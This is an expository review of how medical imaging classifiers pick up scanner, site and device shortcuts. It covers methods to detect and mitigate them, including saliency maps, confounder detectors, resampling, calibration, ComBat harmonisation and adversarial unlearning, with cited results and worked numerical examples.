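A heatmap may highlight a mark that the model doesn't rely on. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs and trained networks to tell the animals apart. These networks relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it became equally common in both classes. The team trained other networks on images where the watermark was unrelated to the animal, and others on images without any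 watermark. All five heatmap methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while the watermark's link to the class in training explained at most 3%. The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model.

A saliency map that highlights the hospital tag on an X-ray is weak evidence that the model uses a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues had better evidence of shortcuts in their COVID-19 detectors because they swapped the markers and measured how the prediction changed.

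Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a similar test on medical images. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees, always in the same class. To be sure the models relied on the cue, they kept only those that switched more than 85% of their predictions to that class when the cue was added to other images. They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the cue, using a similarity score that is almost 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

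For the tag on hand X-rays, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 when the model relied on the tag. They scored 0.46 to 0.61 when it did not, so they partly highlighted the tag even then. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When participants saw heatmaps, their median rating for a model that relied on a planted cue was 3 out of 5, even among those who knew which cues to look for. Participants clearly rejected such a model only when they knew the possible cues and had a tool that measures how strongly predictions depend on a given concept. Because the user has to choose the concept, this tool doesn't help find a confounder nobody has thought of.

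Heatmaps are especially poor at revealing scanner noise and stain because these cover the whole image. A heatmap compares pixels only within one image, so if scanner A adds the same fine grain everywhere, no region stands out. The map may then highlight the ribs or the edge of the heart, as it would for a sound model. A confounder inside the diseased area is just as hard to see. In the glaucoma study, SHAP highlighted the optic disc, which would satisfy most doctors, but the model may have been using the disc's size.

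Some developers hope that doctors will notice when a heatmap highlights the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested a version of this idea by checking whether the concentration of a heatmap on the chest helped to identify wrong predictions. They used 303,768 decisions for each of two chest X-ray models, at the hospital that supplied the training data and at hospitals in California and Hanoi. Adding this measure to an error detector based on the model's own confidence never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011. For one model, heatmaps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at the training hospital and with fewer in Hanoi. Such a measure would also miss confounders inside the chest.

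Comparing heatmaps across a whole dataset can help detect cues that people can't see. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) rank image regions by their average importance to each of three models: the one being tested, one trained on balanced data, and one that predicts the suspected confounder. If the tested model's ranking is closer to the confounder model's than the balanced model's ranking is, the tested model may be taking a shortcut. The method can distinguish a local cue from a diffuse one, but training both comparison models requires confounder labels, so it is useful only after someone has recovered them.

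### Training a detector for one suspected trace

Developers can look for a trace that covers the whole image if they have some idea of what it is. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, started with 46,894 normal chest X-rays and changed the sharpness of a random half. A network trained to separate the two halves can learn to detect only the difference in sharpness, because none of the patients is ill. They trained a second network on contrast in the same way.

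The team then applied these networks to COVID-19 datasets, treating the score for altered sharpness or contrast as if it were a score for the disease. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the positive and negative images are about equally sharp. A value far from 0.5 in either direction means that a classifier could use sharpness to tell them apart. The team checked the method on a dataset whose positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals over the same months. The networks' AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.56 on this dataset, and they separated the classes perfectly after the team deliberately added the trace.

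On COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the AUROC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its own test set and 0.57 to 0.61 on three other datasets. A classifier trained on the well-matched dataset scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same three.

This method needs no scanner labels and can flag a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. But each network finds only the trace it was built to detect. The method also doesn't show why the classes differ, and a disease that clouds the lungs could change contrast by itself. The well-matched dataset suggests that COVID-19 doesn't have much of this effect, but a developer would have to check this for every other disease.

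### Comparing many models

*Ensemble Variability as a Signal of Confounding in Medical Imaging Models* (Lal-Trehan Estrada, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) looks for shortcuts by measuring how much performance varies across an ensemble of many models trained for the same task. The developer doesn't have to name the confounder, but does have to guess which images it might affect. The team creates versions of the dataset with increasing confounding and compares the models' AUROCs on the training, validation and test images. As confounding increases, the scores on the three sets converge and vary less.

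The likely reason is that every model learns an easy cue that works just as well on held-out images from the same source. In an invented example, 20 models that have to learn to detect a faint tumour might score about 0.95 on training images and anywhere from 0.74 to 0.86 on test images. If they can rely on signs of the scanner instead, all 20 might score about 0.98 on both.

The team validated the method on diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and on tumours in brain MRI. They then used it on a task where they already suspected hidden confounders, predicting whether blood flow would be restored after a stroke. High and stable scores are only a warning of a possible confounder, because a disease that is very easy to see would also produce them. If the guess about which images are affected is wrong, the versions of the dataset may not vary the confounder at all.

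### Labelling a handful of examples

If an expert can name the confounder and recognise it, a few labelled images may be enough to label the rest. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, ask an expert to pick 20 images with the cue and 20 without it, half of each from diseased patients. The method then averages the representations z that a pretrained encoder produces for the N images in each group:

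μₛ = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ

Here s is the cue's label (present or absent), and N is 20. Every other image gets the label of whichever average its representation is closest to in direction. The estimated labels had an AUROC of 0.973 for medical devices in chest X-rays and 0.809 for rulers in skin photographs.

SpurCon then uses these labels to train a small network on top of the frozen encoder. Training pushes images with different diagnoses apart and pulls images with the same diagnosis together, most strongly when they show the same patient with and without the cue.

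The team tested it on collapsed lungs and skin cancer. In the collapsed lung training set, 96% of the diseased images showed a device and 99% of the healthy ones did not. In the skin cancer test, the cue was a ruler. The table gives the average accuracy and the accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of diagnosis and cue.

| Method | Lung, worst group | Lung, average | Skin, worst group | Skin, average |
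|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 35.6% | 63.9% | 0.0% | 98.2% |
| Same classifier, rare groups weighted up | 71.0% | 80.0% | 58.6% | 74.8% |
| SpurCon | 73.0% | 80.7% | 65.0% | 80.3% |

The classifier in the middle row also uses the estimated labels and achieves most of the improvement. Estimating the labels therefore seems to matter more than SpurCon's special training, especially for the X-rays. The skin results are less precise because the test set had only 27 cancers with a ruler and 88 without. The skin results also depend on accurate labels. When the team corrupted 20% of the estimated labels, worst-group accuracy fell from 65.0% to 54.7%.

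Experts can easily see devices and rulers in an image, but they can't tell by eye which scanner produced it. But a hospital might be able to trace 20 images to each scanner from its own records. The same procedure might then label the remaining images quite accurately, since representations separate scanners and medical centres so clearly. Nadir and colleagues did not test this.

### What only new data can reveal

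Suppose every diseased image came from scanner A and every healthy one from scanner B, nobody recorded which scanner was used, and the scanner affects how the tissue itself looks in the image. A model that detects the scanner's effect and a model that detects the disease could then give the same answer for every available image. Measuring sharpness might show that the two classes look different, but not whether the scanner or the disease caused the difference. The developer needs images that don't follow this pattern, such as diseased patients scanned on B or the same patients scanned on both machines.

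Adding more hospitals won't help if they all share the confounder, as they often do with portable X-rays. The developer then needs portable X-rays of patients without the disease and standard X-rays of patients with it. Counterfactual images can replace some missing combinations, but only if someone has already thought to change the relevant cue. Asking the contributing hospitals for the original files first usually takes less work, since their archives may still have the headers missing from the dataset.

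## Do balanced sampling and harmonisation solve the problem?

Once developers know which scanner or hospital produced each image, they can try several remedies without changing the encoder's training objective. These remedies change which images the network is trained on, how the images look, or the finished model's outputs.

### Balancing the training data

Resampling changes how often each combination of scanner and diagnosis appears in training, so that the scanner no longer predicts the disease. Developers can discard images from the common combinations or give more weight to the rare ones, as testers do to build a balanced test set. They can also oversample, as Müller and Berens did, by drawing images from the rare combinations repeatedly. In the worked example from the start, developers would repeat the 50 healthy images from scanner A and the 50 diseased ones from scanner B until there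 were 450 of each.

After any of these changes, half of each scanner's images show disease, so recognising the scanner no longer lowers the loss. Balanced training can work well, as it did for Bender and colleagues' photoacoustic models and in Nadir and colleagues' collapsed-lung experiment.

Oversampling adds no new patients, however. The network trains on the same 50 healthy people from scanner A nine times, and may memorise them instead of learning what healthy tissue looks like on that scanner. As with balanced test sets, each further variable also leaves fewer images in each group. Balancing two scanners, two sexes and four age bands as well as the diagnosis means filling 32 groups, and some will be nearly empty. Müller and Berens got better results by combining resampling with subspace splitting, a training method covered in the next section.

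Resampling fails when the data contain no images for one combination of scanner and diagnosis. If scanner A took no images of healthy patients, every image from A will show disease, however developers repeat or weight the images. They can break the link between scanner and disease only by dropping A and training on B alone. If B also took no images of diseased patients, they can't do that either, because B's images would all be of healthy patients.

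### Correcting the predictions afterwards

Developers can also make the correction after training. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, start from the observation that an ordinary classifier learns a different starting probability of disease for each group in its training data. They adjust every prediction to what it would have been if all groups had the same share of diseased patients. In terms of odds, the adjustment is

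new odds = old odds × (reference odds of disease / odds of disease in the group)

In the worked example, a patient with the sign had odds of disease of 36 to 1 on scanner A and 4 to 9 on scanner B. Adjusting to a reference prevalence of 50% divides the odds on A by 9 and multiplies those on B by 9. Both become 4 to 1, or 80%, which is the probability based on the sign alone.

Kina and Petersen tested the idea on detecting collapsed lungs, with chest drains as the shortcut. They fitted separate calibration curves for images with and without a drain, using validation images weighted to equal prevalence. For a standard network, AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on test images where relying on the drain gave the wrong answer, and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 where it gave the right one. The network had therefore learned real signs of disease, but the drain had outweighed them in its final score. The test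 set had only 100 images, and a drain is a more local cue than a scanner's noise or contrast.

The method can only be applied if each new patient's group is known. That is easier for scanners than for drains, since a hospital normally knows which machine it used. But a scanner absent from the validation data has no calibration curve. The formula also fails if every patient from one scanner had the same diagnosis, because the group's odds are then zero or infinite.

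### Recolouring slides and rescaling scans

Harmonisation tries to make data from different scanners or centres look alike. For pathology slides, one of the most common methods of stain normalisation is Macenko normalisation. It converts each pixel to optical density, the negative logarithm of the fraction of light that passes through the tissue. On this scale the effects of the two stains add up:

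density = amount of haematoxylin × its colour + amount of eosin × its colour

One method of stain normalisation estimates the two stain colours from the slide, calculates how much of each stain every pixel contains, and rebuilds the image using those amounts and the stain colours of a reference slide. This corrects differences in hue and depth of stain. It can't restore detail lost to a scanner's focus or compression, or undo the effects of how the laboratory fixed and cut the tissue.

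*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied Macenko normalisation to patches before passing them to existing pathology foundation models. When tumour classifiers were trained at some institutions and tested at another, normalisation slightly improved or slightly worsened performance. In another test, all the normal lymph node tissue in the training set came from one Dutch hospital and all the tumour tissue from another, and the hospitals were swapped in the test set. Without normalisation, AUROC fell to nearly zero. Normalisation improved it but did not fix the problem, and in a similar test on lung cancer, no existing model scored above 0.5 even with normalised images.

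In their own alternative, a general-purpose language model that accepts images describes the cells and tissue structure in words, under instructions to ignore colour and brightness. A text encoder then turns the description into numbers. In the lymph node test, AUROC stayed almost perfect even when the hospitals were swapped. In the lung test it fell, but less than it did for the other models. The approach is promising but needs larger tests, because these two datasets contained only 56 and 30 slides.

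A more basic problem with MRI is that brightness has no fixed unit. The simplest correction, z-score normalisation, subtracts the scan's average brightness from every point and divides by the standard deviation. Histogram matching reshapes the whole distribution of brightness to match a reference scan. White Stripe rescales the image so that healthy-looking white matter in the brain has a standard brightness. Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour (2025), in *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, point out that disease can interfere with the last two methods, because bright lesions distort the histogram and some patients have diseased white matter.

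If one scanner doubles every brightness value and adds ten, z-score normalisation removes the difference completely. It doesn't remove differences in noise, sharpness or the relative contrast of tissues. Guo, Lu and colleagues normalised all their images this way in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) and still found that models usually did worse on scanners from other manufacturers. The average drop in AUROC was 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT, where acquisition is more standardised. Each model had trained on one group of scanners, so these drops reflect domain shift and not a shortcut.

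*Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* (Souza, Wilms and colleagues, 2023) tested whether intensity harmonisation hides the site by training networks to identify it. The study used the same brain scans from 41 sites as the Parkinson's study described earlier, and prepared them in three ways. The first version had standard preprocessing, and the second also had histogram matching. The third replaced each scan with a deformation map, which records how much each part of the brain has to expand or shrink to fit a standard atlas and contains no brightness values.

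| Input | Accuracy in identifying the site |
|---|---|
| Preprocessed scans | 85% |
| Scans after histogram matching | 85% |
| Deformation maps | 54% |

As a control, the team shuffled the scans into ten artificial sites. Accuracy fell to about 10%, the level expected from guessing, so the networks' earlier accuracy had come from real differences between sites.

Some of those differences came from the people scanned rather than the scanners. The networks identified the site from the deformation maps for 74% of healthy participants but only 32% of patients, and for 60% of people aged 60 or over but only 36% of younger ones. The sites had recruited different groups, and brain shape changes with age and disease. Scanners can also distort shape, and the software that fits a brain to the atlas makes errors. So not all of the 54% can be counted as a failure to remove scanner effects. But histogram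 matching made no difference to the networks' ability to identify the site, so it offers little protection against a classifier using the site as a shortcut. The later Parkinson's studies addressed the separate question of whether disease classifiers do this.

Generative networks can redraw a scan in another scanner's style. Yang and colleagues warn that these networks may also add or erase subtle signs of disease, and that few image-based methods account for a link between site and biology. Making the scans more alike from the start is safer. Yang and colleagues describe open software that runs the same sequence of radio pulses on different manufacturers' machines. In one comparison, it reduced the variation between two scanners in a measure of brain tissue structure by 35–50%. The software can't help with scans that hospitals have already collected.

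### How ComBat works

ComBat corrects measurements taken from an image, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex or the numbers in a representation. Statisticians developed it for gene-expression data, and it is now the standard harmonisation method in brain imaging. Its model for each feature is

feature = overall mean + covariate effects + centre shift + centre-scaled noise

or, for patient j at centre i,

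y_ij = α + X_ij β + γ_i + δ_i ε_ij

Here X_ij contains covariates such as age and sex, whose effects β the user wants to keep. The shift γ_i raises or lowers the feature for everyone at the centre, and δ_i makes the centre's noise ε_ij larger or smaller. After estimating these terms, ComBat removes the shift and the scaling:

corrected y_ij = (y_ij − α − X_ij β − γ_i) / δ_i + α + X_ij β

A centre with few patients may have an unusual average for one feature by chance. ComBat handles this with empirical Bayes estimation, which treats the centre's shifts across features as draws from a common distribution and pulls each one towards their average. The weight on the feature's own estimate is nτ² / (nτ² + s²), where n is the number of patients at the centre, τ² is the variance of the shifts across features and s² is the variance of the noise.

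Suppose one feature appears to have shifted by 3 units at a centre where the average shift across features is 1. If τ² is 0.2 and s² is 1, ComBat estimates that feature's shift as 2 with five patients and 2.9 with 95. ComBat estimates shifts and scales for each centre, so it can't correct images from a centre that wasn't in the data used to fit it. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) cites an earlier recommendation of at least 20 people per site.

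### When the centre and the disease are linked

Suppose disease adds 2 units to a feature and scanner A adds 1. Scanners A and B have equal numbers of patients, but 90% of the patients on A are ill, compared with 10% on B. The feature then averages 2.8 on A and 0.2 on B. A simple correction subtracts each scanner's average from its patients' values.

| Group | Share of the scanner's patients | Original value | Corrected value |
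|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A, ill | 90% | 3 | 0.2 |
| Scanner A, healthy | 10% | 1 | −1.8 |
| Scanner B, ill | 10% | 2 | 1.8 |
| Scanner B, healthy | 90% | 0 | −0.2 |

Before correction, ill patients average 2.9 and healthy ones 0.1, so the gap of 2.8 is larger than the true effect of 2. After correction, the averages are 0.36 and −0.36, a gap of only 0.72. The correction removed the whole 2.6-unit difference between the scanners' averages, but only 1 unit of that came from the scanner, and the other 1.6 came from the disease.

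When two scanners contribute equal numbers of scans and have mirrored disease rates, as in this example, the share of the true gap that remains is 1 − φ², where φ measures the link between scanner and disease. This share falls from 100% with no link to 36% at a φ of 0.8 and zero with a perfect link. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* (Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig, 2015) describes the same problem in gene-expression studies, where adjusting for batch usually shrinks the real differences between groups that are unevenly distributed across batches.

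The standard solution is to enter the diagnosis as a covariate. ComBat then compares ill and healthy patients within each scanner, correctly attributes 2 units to disease and 1 to scanner A, and removes only the scanner effect. This works on the training data, but correcting a new patient's data also requires that patient's diagnosis, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict.

The diagnosis cancels out of the formula only if the scanners differ by a shift alone. If their scaling also differs, the diagnosis entered for a scan leaks into its corrected value. For example, if scanner A's δ is 2, entering "ill" instead of "healthy" for the same scan raises the corrected value by 1 unit, half the true effect of the disease.

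Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*. They took brain scans of 100 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and 10 healthy controls from one site, and of 10 patients and 100 controls from another. These proportions are close to the 90% and 10% in the example. They also built a dataset with equal numbers of patients and controls at each site. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the patients.

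| Treatment of the data | Site and diagnosis linked | Not linked |
|---|---|---|
| No harmonisation | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ComBat without the diagnosis | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ComBat with everyone's diagnosis, including test patients | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ComBat with pretended diagnoses | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The test patients in the linked dataset had the same link as the training patients, so the 0.81 probably includes a gain from recognising the site. Losing that gain may explain part of the fall to 0.64. But 0.64 is below the 0.71 of the unlinked dataset, which suggests that ComBat also removed real signs of disease. The team's test on age is clearer evidence of this kind of loss. When each of four sites supplied a different age range, ComBat without age as a covariate removed so much information that the model predicted the average age for everyone.

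The last row shows the team's own method, which does not use the true diagnosis. It harmonises each new scan twice, once as if the person were ill and once as if healthy, and a second model combines the two predictions. In simulated data where only the site predicted the label, the method lowered accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its score of 0.84 on the real scans is harder to interpret, because a model that still used the site would also score well there. When site and diagnosis were unlinked, no form of harmonisation meaningfully improved on pooling the data.

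Another solution, proposed in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, is to estimate the scanner effects from healthy people only and use those estimates to correct everyone's data. In the example, healthy people average 1 on scanner A and 0 on scanner B, so this gives the correct shift. But this requires enough healthy people at every site. *Robust-ComBat* (2026) points out that most people scanned in ordinary clinics are ill, and that their diagnoses are often unknown when the hospital harmonises the data.

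ComBat can misestimate site effects even when the user includes covariates such as age. If one site scanned young people and another scanned old ones, the model has to extrapolate how the feature changes with age into the range each site is missing, usually along a straight line. *When no answer is better than a wrong answer* (Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues, 2025) proposes matching people across sites first and estimating the site effects only from comparable groups. In the paper's simulations, this removed site effects much better than ordinary ComBat when the relationship between covariate and feature was curved and the sites' covariate ranges overlapped little.

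Their method gives no answer if the overlap is too small. Among 27 brain-imaging datasets, 242 of the 351 pairs had fewer than 30 people left after matching on age, sex and continent. Resampling fails for the same reason when a combination is missing. A formula can still produce a corrected number, but that number depends on an assumption that nobody can check with the data.

### ComBat on the representations of foundation models

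Since ComBat works on any list of numbers, developers can apply it to a foundation model's representations without retraining the model. Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, did this with scans of brain activity from nine sites. For one model, BrainLM, ComBat reduced a linear classifier's accuracy in identifying the site from 94% to 29%, but a nonlinear classifier's only from 90% to 64%. ComBat adjusts the average and spread of each number separately, so it can leave differences between sites in how the numbers vary together. It barely changed accuracy in diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

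Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether ComBat makes pathology classifiers rely less on the medical centre. They used six foundation models and four datasets, each with slides from two centres. The tasks were to distinguish benign from malignant skin tumours, detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, and tell apart two types of breast cancer and two types of lung cancer.

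The foundation models represent patches individually, so each classifier also needed an aggregator, a small network that combines all the patches of a slide into one representation. The team tried ABMIL, which takes a weighted average of the patches, and TransMIL, a transformer that also models the relationships between them.

They measured the link between centre and diagnosis with Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (M × min(classes − 1, centres − 1)))

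Here M is the number of training slides, and χ² measures how far the slide counts for each combination of class and centre differ from those expected if class and centre were not linked. With two classes and two centres, V is the absolute value of φ. The team trained classifiers on the same number of slides at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and always tested them on slides with no link between class and centre.

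Their summary score, the AUCC, is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) against V. Models that are both accurate and stable score higher, but a model can still get a fairly high score when its balanced accuracy falls to chance at V = 1. For example, a model with balanced accuracies of 90%, 88%, 85%, 75% and 50% at the five levels of V would score 79.5.

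Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, across models and datasets. The table gives the AUCC averaged over the four datasets.

| Foundation model | ABMIL | ABMIL with ComBat | TransMIL | TransMIL with ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 85.0 | 84.0 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| KEEP | 76.5 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| Virchow2 | 72.2 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| UNI2 | 71.9 | 70.7 | 70.3 | 69.8 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 67.7 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
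| Kaiko | 67.3 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 66.0 |

ComBat lowered the AUCC in 34 of the 48 combinations of model, aggregator and dataset and raised it in the other 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points. A developer could not have known in advance whether it would help. It helped in 9 of 12 combinations on the lymph node slides, by up to 7.8 points, but hurt in 11 of 12 on the breast cancer types, by up to 8.5 points.

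ComBat may have removed signs of disease along with the effects of the centre, as in the two-scanner example, which would explain the losses. Carretero and colleagues don't report whether they entered the diagnosis as a covariate. They also give the effect of ComBat only as a change in AUCC, so it might have helped where the link between centre and diagnosis was strong and done harm where there was none. The breast cancer dataset also had only 39 slides of the rarer type. Still, the result agrees with PathoROB, where stain normalisation and batch correction together removed only part of the damage.

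The choice of foundation model mattered far more than ComBat did. CONCH and KEEP, which were both trained on images paired with text, had the highest scores with either aggregator, and their representations grouped slides by centre the least. On the breast cancer types, they scored between 86 and 91 without correction, while the other four models scored between 59 and 67.

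## How can scanner and site labels shape the representation during training?

Developers can also put the scanner or hospital label into the encoder's training objective, so that the encoder learns to treat the scanner differently from the disease.

Researchers might aim for a representation from which nobody could tell which scanner took the image. Or they might let the representation keep that information but confine it to a part that the disease classifier doesn't use.

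### Training against a scanner classifier

The usual way to make a representation blind is adversarial training with gradient reversal, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced in 2015. The encoder feeds two classifiers, one for the disease and one for the scanner. The scanner classifier learns to minimise its own loss, L_scanner. The encoder and the disease classifier learn to minimise

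L = L_disease − λ L_scanner

Both losses are cross-entropies, and λ sets the weight on hiding the scanner relative to detecting the disease. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's objective improves when the scanner classifier's predictions get worse.

In each training step, the images pass forward through the encoder and both classifiers, and gradients from the two losses pass backwards. The gradients from the scanner loss first improve the scanner classifier. A gradient reversal layer then multiplies them by −λ before they reach the encoder, so they change the encoder in the direction that makes the scanner harder to identify. Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing uses the same arrangement, with the opposite sign for λ.

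Developers need the scanner labels only during training. The prostate cancer model in *Causal-Adversarial Probing of Clinical Covariates for Prostate MRI Grading* (2026) was trained with gradient reversal to suppress clinical variables, and it grades a new patient from the MRI scan alone.

Training two networks with opposed objectives can fail to remove scanner information. *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal* (Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete, 2021) tested gradient reversal on two brain MRI datasets, and the scanner classifier ended up right only 7.2% of the time. Because the classifier had only two options, reversing its answers would make it right about 93% of the time, so the representation still contained information about the scanner.

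They therefore replaced the reversed gradient with a confusion loss. For an image to which the scanner classifier gives probabilities p₁ to p_N for N scanners, it is

confusion loss = −(1/N) Σₖ log pₖ

The confusion loss is lowest when the scanner classifier gives every scanner the same probability. With two scanners, the loss is 0.69 for probabilities of 50% and 50%, and 2.31 for 99% and 1%, whichever scanner is the right one. Making the classifier confidently wrong therefore does not reduce the loss. Each batch of images goes through three training steps. The first improves the main prediction, the second improves the scanner classifier with the encoder frozen, and the third changes the encoder to lower the confusion loss with the scanner classifier frozen.

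### Early results with MRI scanners

Kamnitsas, Baumgartner and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation in brain lesion segmentation with adversarial networks*, used adversarial training to outline brain injuries on scans of 61 patients from one Siemens machine and 41 from another. In the second set, a more sensitive type of scan replaced one of the types in the first. The network learned to outline injuries only from the first set, while the scanner classifier saw images from both, without injury outlines. They left out the adversarial term for the first ten passes through the data so that an untrained scanner classifier wouldn't mislead the encoder, then gradually increased the term's weight.

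They scored the outlines on the second scanner by their overlap with an expert's, where 100% is a perfect match. A network trained on the first scanner alone scored 15.7%, and adversarial training raised this to 62.7%. A network trained on labelled images from the second scanner scored 63.5%. However, leaving out the mismatched type of scan, a much simpler fix, scored 59.7%, about three points below adversarial training. This was also a problem of domain shift, since the scanner gave no information about where the injury lay.

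Dinsdale's team predicted healthy people's ages from brain scans in three collections, each from a different scanner. After ordinary training, a classifier could identify the scanner from the representation with 96% accuracy. After the team applied their method, which they call unlearning, accuracy fell to 34%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. On ABIDE, a collection from 16 scanners, accuracy fell from 55.9% to 6.4%, also close to chance. The average error in predicted age stayed between 2.6 and 3.9 years on the three collections, slightly lower than before on two of them and slightly higher on the third.

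Unlearning showed its clearest benefit on a scanner the network had never seen. Networks trained on the two smaller collections were off by 5.7 years on the largest one, UK Biobank. Giving each training scanner equal weight reduced this to 4.6 years, and unlearning reduced it to 3.4, about the same error as training on UK Biobank itself. Unlearning made little difference when either of the other two collections was the unseen one.

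It is less certain that the representations contained no scanner information. The team measured what remained by further training the same scanner classifier that the encoder had learned to defeat, and a new classifier might have found more. *Scanner Invariant Representations for Diffusion MRI Harmonization* describes a related method that penalises scanner information in the representation directly. According to *Overview of Scanner Invariant Representations* (2020), a classifier trained afterwards could still identify, 41% of the time, which of four combinations of scanner and protocol had produced a scan, compared with 25% by chance. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports that later probes recovered confounders after adversarial training.

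Where developers attach the scanner classifier also matters. Kamnitsas and colleagues connected it to several layers at once so that deeper layers couldn't recover scanner information that earlier ones had removed. Dinsdale's team found that the last layer worked best for outlining brain tissue. When they attached the classifier only at the narrow middle of the network, the scanner could still be identified at the end of the network with 100% accuracy.

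### What blindness costs

Removing all scanner information from the representation forces the model to make errors when disease rates differ between scanners, however well it is trained. In the worked example from the start, scanners A and B each took 500 images, and diseased patients made up 90% of A's images and 10% of B's. If the predictions are independent of the scanner, the model must call the same share of images diseased on both.

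| Called diseased on each scanner | Fewest errors on A | Fewest errors on B | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 50 | 50% |
| 50 | 400 | 0 | 60% |
| 250 | 200 | 200 | 60% |
| 450 | 0 | 400 | 60% |

In the third row, scanner A has 450 diseased patients and scanner B has 50. A model that labels 250 images from each scanner as diseased must miss at least 200 diseased patients on scanner A and produce at least 200 false alarms on scanner B. That makes at least 400 errors in 1,000 images, no matter how clearly the disease shows.

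In general, suppose the model calls a share q of the images diseased on each scanner. If π_A and π_B are the true shares, the error rates e_A and e_B must be at least |π_A − q| and |π_B − q|. Adding the two gives

e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to argue against removing all information about patients' sex or race from representations. For the two scanners here, the right-hand side of the bound is 0.8. They took equal numbers of images, so the overall error rate is at least 0.4 and accuracy cannot exceed 60%.

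The rule that uses only the real sign of disease is right 80% of the time, but it breaks the condition because scanner A has more diseased patients. It calls 74% of scanner A's images diseased and 26% of scanner B's. A classifier could identify the scanner from these predictions with 74% accuracy, so adversarial training would penalise the encoder even though the rule never uses the scanner. ComBat has the same problem when the user leaves the diagnosis out of the covariates.

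### Blindness within each diagnosis

Developers can avoid the limit with a weaker condition, which requires the representation to be independent of the scanner among diseased patients and, separately, among healthy ones. The sign-only rule meets this condition because it flags 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones on both scanners. A perfect detector also meets it. Developers can enforce the condition by comparing the scanners within each diagnosis, as long as each scanner has patients with and without the disease.

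Resampling first also removes the limit. Once half of each scanner's images show disease, π_A and π_B are equal and the bound on the errors is zero. The sign-only rule then flags half of the images on each scanner, so the scanner classifier can't use the flags to distinguish the scanners.

Dinsdale and colleagues used a third version, in which the network learns the main task from all participants but unlearns the scanner only on a comparable subset. They reduced two of their datasets, UK Biobank and OASIS, so that the participants' ages barely overlapped between them, then tested across the whole age range. The table gives the average error in years on each dataset.

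| Overlap in age | Ordinary training | Unlearning on everyone | Unlearning on the overlap only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16.5 and 15.5 | 6.1 and 4.4 | 5.5 and 4.4 |
| 10 years | 9.7 and 13.6 | 4.2 and 4.3 | 3.9 and 4.0 |
| 15 years | 8.9 and 10.4 | 3.8 and 4.4 | 3.8 and 4.0 |

Unlearning helped a great deal even when applied to everyone, and restricting it to the overlap helped a little more. The restriction mattered much more for removing patients' sex from data in which 80% of the younger people were women and 80% of the older ones were men. Unlearning on everyone made training unstable, and the errors rose from 3.5 and 4.9 years to 5.3 and 5.6. Unlearning on a balanced subset gave errors of 3.5 and 4.5 years and made sex almost impossible to read from the representation.

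Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of independence on five tables of personal data and two chest X-ray tasks. On one of the tables, overall independence lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71, while independence within each outcome lowered it only to 0.89. On the X-rays, neither kind lowered the AUROC by more than 0.01. This is only weak evidence that independence preserves performance, because the disease rates of men and women differed much less than in the worked example and sex was not fully removed. It could still be predicted with an AUROC of at least 0.60, down from 0.98.

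The difference also matters after training if the disease becomes more common at one hospital but looks the same in the images. A representation that was independent of the hospital within each diagnosis stays so, but one that was independent of the hospital overall becomes dependent on it.

Independence within each diagnosis also has drawbacks. Patients at a cancer centre may have more advanced tumours than patients at a general hospital. The encoder would have to represent tumours of different severity in the same way to make diseased patients from both sites look alike. Parikh's team makes this point about groups of patients. The predicted probabilities will also be wrong for each scanner whenever disease rates really differ between scanners. In the worked example, patients with the sign would get the same score on either scanner, although those on scanner A are much more likely to be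 ill.

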